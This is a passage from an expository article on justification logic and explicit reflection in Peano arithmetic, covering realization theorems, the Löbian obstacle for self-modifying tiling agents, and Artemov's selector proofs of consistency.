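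- w belongs to E(t,F);
- F is true at every world accessible from w.

The second condition is the usual one for belief in modal logic. So t:F can be false either because F is not believed or because t is the wrong reason for it. The evidence function must also respect the operations. If w belongs to E(s,F → G) and to E(t,F), it belongs to E(s·t,G), and E(s+t,F) includes E(s,F) and E(t,F). If every world is accessible from itself, t:F → F holds.

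The standard application is the Red Barn example of Alvin Goldman and Saul Kripke. A driver passes through an area full of fake barns, none of them red, and happens to look at a real red barn. Intuitively, the driver does not know that it is a barn (B), since a fake would have looked the same. But the driver does know that it is a red barn (B ∧ R), and this implies B. With only □, knowledge seems not to carry over to known consequences. Now name the reasons:

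1. u:B, where u is the barn-like appearance.
2. v:(B ∧ R), where v is the appearance of a red barn.
3. a:(B ∧ R → B), where a justifies a logical truth.
4. Application gives (a·v):B.

The driver knows B for the reason a·v but merely believes it for the reason u. These are different reasons for the same proposition, so there is no conflict. The logic does not determine which reasons yield knowledge. We stipulate in the example that v does and u does not, and we further assume that a·v yields knowledge because a and v do. Someone who denies that knowledge carries over to known consequences can reject that further assumption and still accept every line of the derivation.

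A Fitting model can show which reason a conclusion depends on, as in an example from Bertrand Russell. A man believes that the late Prime Minister's name began with "B" (call this proposition B). This is true, since it was Campbell Bannerman, but the man thinks it was Balfour. Let w be this wrong reason and r a right one. From r:B and r:B → B we get B, and therefore w:B → B, so the wrong reason also seems to guarantee the truth. This derivation depends on r:B, and without that assumption w:B → B can fail. Consider a model with one world, from which no world is accessible. B is false there, and every term is evidence for every formula, except that r is not evidence for B. Then w:B is true and r:B is false, so r:B → B holds and w:B → B fails.

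### How far realization reaches

Realization theorems now cover many modal logics besides S4. Each of the infinitely many Geach logics, which include T, S4 and S5, has a justification counterpart. A Geach logic extends K by finitely many axioms of the form ◇…◇□…□X → □…□◇…◇X, where ◇ means ¬□¬ and each block of operators can have any length, including zero.

The counterparts often lose the connection with arithmetic, and negative introspection was the first case. Eric Pacuit and Natalia Rubtsova gave S5 a counterpart with the axiom ¬t:F → ?t:(¬t:F). This fails for derivations in PA, since ?t does not depend on F and would need infinitely many conclusions. Akbar Tabatabai's two-place operation avoids this because its other input identifies the formula. The logic S4.2, which adds ◇□X → □◇X to S4, has a counterpart with the axiom

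f(t,u):(¬t:X) ∨ g(t,u):(¬u:¬X).

The idea is plausible, since t cannot be a proof of X while u is a proof of ¬X, and f and g supply a justification for whichever of the two fails. But f(t,u) and g(t,u) do not depend on X, so if they are read as derivations in PA, they again need infinitely many conclusions. It is also unknown whether the realization theorem for S4.2 has a constructive proof.

GL, by contrast, has an arithmetical meaning, but explicit arithmetical proofs can realize only some of its principles. Evan Goris showed that these are exactly the ones S4 also proves, which excludes Löb's principle. Yavorskaya and Popova (2025), in *On Semantics of First-Order Justification Logic with Binding Modalities*, nevertheless credit Meghdad Ghari, Daniyar Shamkanov and Fitting with several justification counterparts of GL for which realization holds. These results are compatible because the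 terms of an exact counterpart of GL cannot behave like the proofs of LP. Such a counterpart cannot have explicit reflection, t:F → F, as a general law, since erasing the terms would give □F → F, which GL does not prove.

The method also extends to intuitionistic modal logics. *Justification Logic for Intuitionistic Modal Logic (Extended Technical Report)* (2025) proves realization for one such logic by induction on derivations. When two branches assign different terms to the same formula, the proof finds a common realization for both. *Intuitionistic Justification Logic, Semantically* (2026) instead uses models to obtain a result for IK, the intuitionistic version of K. If a formula has no provable "pre-realization" (a version with extra conjunctions and disjunctions), some model refutes the formula. A further step called condensing removes the extra connectives.

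Quantifiers set a firmer limit. Artemov and Tatiana Yavorskaya proved in 2001 that no algorithm can list all the valid formulas of the first-order logic of proofs under its arithmetical reading, so no axiom system can be complete for it. Rostislav Yavorsky proved the same for LP with quantifiers over proofs. Even so, in 2011 Artemov and Yavorskaya gave a first-order system, FOLP, in which every theorem of first-order S4 has a realization. Its notation distinguishes a proof of a formula Φ(x) with x left free from a proof of Φ(x) for a given value of x. Yavorskaya and Popova add a □ with the same distinction and prove completeness for a version of Fitting's models, but not for arithmetic.

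## Can a formal reasoner trust its own proofs?

Explicit reflection takes PA from "n is a proof of F" to F for any particular number n. A reasoner that wants to rely on its own proofs in general needs more, because it does not know in advance which proofs it will find. How much PA can supply depends on where the quantifier over proofs stands. Write n:F for Proof(n, F) and ∀x for "for all numbers x", and compare three claims:

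- For each number n, PA proves n:F → F.
- PA proves ∀x □(x:F → F), which means that every such instance has a proof.
- PA proves ∀x (x:F → F).

The claim about separate instances is explicit reflection, and it holds for every F. The version with ∀x □ also holds for every F, and Gadsby (2025) credits it to Solomon Feferman in *Properties of Selector Proofs*. We can prove it by carrying out inside PA the earlier case argument for explicit reflection.

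The single sentence ∀x (x:F → F), however, is equivalent to "if some x is a proof of F, then F", or □F → F, because F does not mention x. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this sentence only when it already proves F. To derive it from ∀x □(x:F → F), PA would have to drop the □, which itself requires reflection.

PA can also prove every instance of a principle without being able to prove that it does, as with Nogina's principle t:□F → F. When F is ⊥, the principle becomes ¬t:□⊥, and PA proves ¬n:□⊥ for each n by computation. But PA does not prove ∀x □¬x:□⊥. If it did, we could argue within PA as follows. Suppose x is a proof of □⊥. Then x:□⊥ is provable by computation, and ¬x:□⊥ is also provable, so ⊥ is provable. PA would therefore prove □□⊥ → □⊥ and, by Löb's theorem, □⊥, which is false.

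### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) encountered the missing sentence when they asked how an AI system could approve changes to itself. They modelled agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, and called them "tiling" agents because the pattern repeats. The most straightforward formal version runs into a difficulty with Löb's theorem, which they named the Löbian obstacle. They required proof for approval because a small risk of catastrophic error at each self-modification would add up over many. In their announcement, they concede that the model is very far from how a realistic AI would work, but argue that anyone who cannot solve the simple case is also far from building a stable self-modifying system.

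The forum post *Overcoming the Loebian obstacle using evidence logic* illustrates the problem with an agent called Lucy, which takes an action only after proving that the action is good. Lucy considers building a successor, Lucy2, that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. Suppose this theory is PA with some facts about the world added, and let □ stand for provability in it. By studying Lucy2's design, Lucy can prove

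Lucy2 does b → □Good(b).

Lucy is trying to prove "Lucy2 does b → Good(b)", and for this it still needs □Good(b) → Good(b). Lucy can prove this implication for actions it has already proved good. But if Lucy can prove that b is bad, then proving the implication for b would require proving that no proof of Good(b) exists, and therefore that Lucy's own theory is consistent. Lucy could avoid the problem by examining all of Lucy2's actions beforehand, but there would then be little reason to build Lucy2, whose purpose is to find good actions that Lucy has not thought of.

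The following account of what explicit reflection offers Lucy is an inference from the theorems above, not a result from the literature on tiling. If Lucy2 submits a proof n of Good(b) before acting, Lucy can check n and conclude Good(b). This is somewhat useful, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. But Lucy must stay to check every proof. Lucy can't avoid this by building a proof checker into Lucy2 and leaving, because to approve the checker in advance, Lucy would need to know that whenever any x passes as a proof of Good(b), b is good. This is the sentence ∀x (x:Good(b) → Good(b)), which is unprovable. Lucy can prove ∀x □(x:Good(b) → Good(b)), so it knows in advance that it will be able to accept any proof once it sees it, but this isn't enough to approve the checker in advance.

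Switching to a constructive logic does not remove the obstacle, because the derivation of Löb's theorem never uses excluded middle and so also works in intuitionistic arithmetic. The switch might seem to help because a constructive proof that a proof exists has to produce one. A commenter on the post about Lucy considered this idea and rightly doubted that Lucy could still reason about Lucy2 in full generality.

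The same conflict affects S4 when □ means "the agent knows". Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, argues that Jaakko Hintikka's S4 logic of knowledge becomes inconsistent once the agent can form a sentence B equivalent to □B → F, because Löb's theorem is then derivable alongside S4's reflection axiom. Ahrenbach objects to banning such sentences because people can reason about ones like "If I know this sentence is true, then 1+1=2".

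In arithmetic, naming the proof removes the conflict without any ban. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence B that PA proves equivalent to ¬n:B, which means "n is not a proof of this sentence". Explicit reflection gives n:B → B, so n:B implies its own negation. PA therefore proves ¬n:B, and hence B. This proof of B has a code other than n, so no contradiction follows. With □B in place of n:B, any proof of B would produce the contradiction.

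### Explicit reflection in proof checkers

Designers of theorem provers face a version of Lucy's problem when users want to add new inference rules. *On Explicit Reflection in Theorem Proving and Formal Verification* (Artemov 1999) considers a verification system V, such as PA or a set theory, and a new rule "from A, infer B". The rule is safe if adding it to V yields no new theorems.

A natural test is whether V proves □A → □B, but this does not guarantee that V proves B whenever it proves A. If V proves A, it proves □A and therefore □B, yet a theory can prove □B without proving B. For example, PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. So V must also prove B whenever it proves □B. V cannot prove that it meets this condition, because it would then prove □□⊥ → □⊥ and, by Löb's theorem, □⊥. A stronger theory can certify V but then needs certification itself, and so on up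 a "reflection tower". Artemov shows that the natural theory for verifying the whole tower contains every true sentence of the form "all numbers have property P", where P is decidable. No algorithm can list the theorems of that theory.

Artemov instead asks for a computable function f such that V proves y:A → f(y):B. Any derivation that uses the new rule can then be converted, step by step, into a derivation in V of the same conclusion by inserting f(y) wherever the rule leads from a proof y of A to B. V can prove that this conversion always succeeds, so the method needs no assumptions beyond V. The practical advice to designers is to require f with every new rule.

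This result covers all future proofs at once without contradicting Löb's theorem, because V proves only that every derivation in the extended system can be translated into one in V, not that the conclusions are true. This would still be useful to Lucy. If Lucy2's extra rules come with such translations, Lucy can prove in advance that all of Lucy2's theorems are theorems of Lucy's own theory, so Lucy2 is no more likely to prove something false than Lucy is.

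### Artemov's consistency proof

The statement ∀x □(x:F → F) belongs to a type that Artemov has since studied in its own right. Take a sequence of sentences F(0), F(1), F(2), … that a program can generate. A selector proof of this sequence in PA has two parts:

- a selector, which is a computable function s that returns a PA-proof of F(n) for each n;
- a verifier, which is an ordinary PA-proof of ∀x s(x):F(x).

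Under the BHK interpretation, a proof of "for all x, F(x)" similarly consists of a construction that handles each x and a proof that the construction works. Selector proofs also arise from realization. If one writes the universal statement as □∀x□F(x) in first-order S4, realization turns the inner box into the selector and the outer box into the verifier.

In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2024) argues that mathematicians routinely rely on selector proofs. Complete induction is the principle that if a property holds of x whenever it holds of every smaller number, then it holds of all numbers. PA has no single sentence that states this for every formula ψ. Textbooks instead give a recipe for proving it for any given ψ by applying ordinary induction to the formula "ψ holds of every number below x". This recipe is a selector, and PA can verify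 it. In Artemov's view, anyone who rejects selector proofs must also deny that PA proves complete induction.

Selector proofs add no new theorems. If PA proves ∀x s(x):F(x), then it proves s(n):F(n) for each n, and F(n) follows by explicit reflection.

Artemov's main application is to the sequence ¬0:⊥, ¬1:⊥, ¬2:⊥, …, where ⊥ is 0=1. The argument appears most clearly in Artemov (2020), in *The Provability of Consistency*. It starts from an arbitrary PA-derivation S:

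1. Compute a number n that bounds the complexity of all the formulas in S, measured by how often their quantifiers alternate between "for all" and "there is".
2. Write down a partial truth predicate Trₙ. Tarski's theorem rules out an arithmetical definition of truth for all sentences, but for each fixed n there is a formula Trₙ that works up to complexity n. For each formula φ in this range, PA proves that Trₙ holds of φ exactly when φ.
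3. Show that every line of S satisfies Trₙ. The axioms in S satisfy it, and the inference rules preserve it.
4. PA proves that 0=1 does not satisfy Trₙ. So 0=1 is not a line of S.

A program can write out this argument as a PA-proof for any given S, and PA can prove that the program always succeeds, so the program is a selector. It has to use a new predicate Trₙ when the complexity of S goes up. If a single formula could replace Trₙ for all derivations, PA would prove Con(PA), contrary to the second incompleteness theorem.

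Artemov concludes that PA proves its own consistency in the sense that David Hilbert intended. On this account, Hilbert's claim concerns only finite derivations, and the sequence expresses it exactly. Con(PA) asserts more, because its quantifier also ranges over the nonstandard elements of a model, which do not code real derivations. Artemov repeated the claim in a 2025 preprint about how strong Con(PA) is. In a later survey, *Provability of Consistency* (2026), he writes that the result removes a "long-standing perceived logical barrier" to self-verifying theorem provers and AI.

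### How much does the selector proof establish?

Gadsby's work makes it possible to measure this. Let T be a theory that extends PA, and let F be a property that PA can decide for each number by computation. Then PA proves that the following two statements are equivalent:

- T proves F(x) for every x;
- Con(T) → ∀x F(x).

Suppose T proves every F(x) and is consistent. If F(x) were false for some x, then T would also prove ¬F(x) by computation and be inconsistent. Conversely, assume Con(T) → ∀x F(x) and take any x. If F(x) is true, T proves it by computation. If F(x) is false, then T is inconsistent and proves everything, including F(x). When PA proves the first statement, a selector also exists, because a program can search for the proof of each F(x).

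For T's own consistency, F(x) is "x is not a T-proof of 0=1", and the condition becomes Con(T) → Con(T). This holds trivially, so T always has a selector proof of its own consistency. The corresponding selector for PA, which Artemov describes, is very unhelpful. Given x, it checks whether x is a proof of 0=1. If not, it writes out the computation that shows this. If so, it appends to x a derivation of ¬x:⊥, which is easy because everything follows from 0=1. This is the case argument for ∀x □(x:F → F) with ⊥ in place of F.

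Artemov accepts that this selector meets the formal definition but denies that it proves consistency. He argues that a genuine proof must also be mathematically convincing, and the formal version shows only that the argument used nothing outside PA. He adds that the usual view needs a similar judgement, because PA proves some contrived consistency formulas, such as J. Barkley Rosser's, which logicians dismiss because they do not really express consistency.

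This is a fair reply to the contrived selector, but the selector built from partial truth predicates has a related weakness. Artemov constructs one in the same way for every theory T that extends PA. PA + ¬Con(PA) therefore has a selector proof of its own consistency, although it also proves the sentence stating that it is inconsistent. The construction would work even for an inconsistent T, because T uses its own axioms to show that they satisfy Trₙ. The argument can therefore persuade only someone who already accepts the axioms. Artemov acknowledges in the 2024 paper that the value of such a proof depends on how much one already trusts T. The proof does show that someone who accepts PA can rule out a contradiction in any given derivation without adding a new principle, such as a general notion of truth.

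Suppose PA proves ∀x Q(x) for a decidable property Q. To conclude that Q(n) is true for every n, we need PA to be consistent, since if Q(n) were false for some n, PA would also prove ¬Q(n). Artemov maintains that we no longer need to assume this, because PA proves its own consistency by a selector proof. But an inconsistent theory would also have a selector proof of its own consistency, so such a proof cannot replace the assumption.

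Gadsby explicitly leaves open the separate question of whether Con(PA) misstates consistency. One reason to doubt that it does is that every universal sentence of PA ranges over nonstandard elements in some models. This is true even of "x + y = y + x for all x and y", and nobody concludes that this sentence misstates a fact about ordinary numbers. Artemov can answer that a PA-proof of a universal sentence does establish the property, and that the only mistake is to infer "PA cannot establish the property" from "PA does not prove the sentence".

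Goodstein sequences are sequences of numbers that can grow enormously before they fall to 0. PA famously cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, which says that all of them reach 0. Gadsby notes that this property nevertheless has a selector proof in PA, as do several other well-known statements that PA cannot prove. If selector proofs count as proofs of the general property, then PA proves Goodstein's theorem after all. It seems better to distinguish the two notions and say that PA proves each case, and proves that it can prove each case, but does not prove the generalization.

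### What an agent gains and still lacks

An agent gains very little from a selector proof that its own theory is consistent. For any derivation, the selector produces a proof that the last line is not 0=1, but the agent can see this by reading the last line.

Selector proofs are more informative when the successor uses a different theory. By Gadsby's equivalence, PA has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory W exactly when it proves Con(PA) → Con(W). For such a W, an agent that reasons in PA can show that its successor's theory is consistent if its own is. Some of these theories are stronger than PA. For example, Anton Freund and Fedor Pakhomov found a selector proof of the consistency of PA extended with a "slow" consistency statement, a weakened form of Con(PA).

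It does not hold for PA + Con(PA), as Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire noticed independently. If it did, PA would prove that Con(PA) implies the consistency of PA + Con(PA), so PA + Con(PA) would prove its own consistency, contrary to the second incompleteness theorem. Gadsby shows that double selectors, in which one selector proves that another works, prove nothing that a single selector does not, because PA already proves that every instance of explicit reflection is provable.

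There is one case in which the agent can have the full universal sentence. PA has infinitely many axioms, and for any finite list W of them, PA proves

∀x (x is a proof of F from W → F).

A selector proof is compact if all the proofs it selects use axioms from a single finite list. PA can then prove ∀x F(x) directly, without the selector. The second incompleteness theorem therefore rules out compact proofs of PA's consistency. Artemov's proof avoids this limit by using more and more axioms as the derivations become more complex. Lucy can therefore approve Lucy2 once and for all, before seeing any proofs, if Lucy2 uses only axioms from a fixed finite list. But Lucy2's theory is then weaker than Lucy's, and Lucy2 can approve a successor in this way only if the successor's theory is weaker still.

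Some recent work on tiling no longer uses proof as the standard of approval. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) cite Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and they sketch results for agents that maximize expected utility. In one result, an agent chooses its entire policy in a single computation. If a policy's value depends only on the behaviour it leads to, the agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because such an agent settles everything at the start and never has to trust a later decision it could not predict. They also prove a version for agents that decide one step at a time, but it assumes that the agent's separate decisions are already well coordinated.
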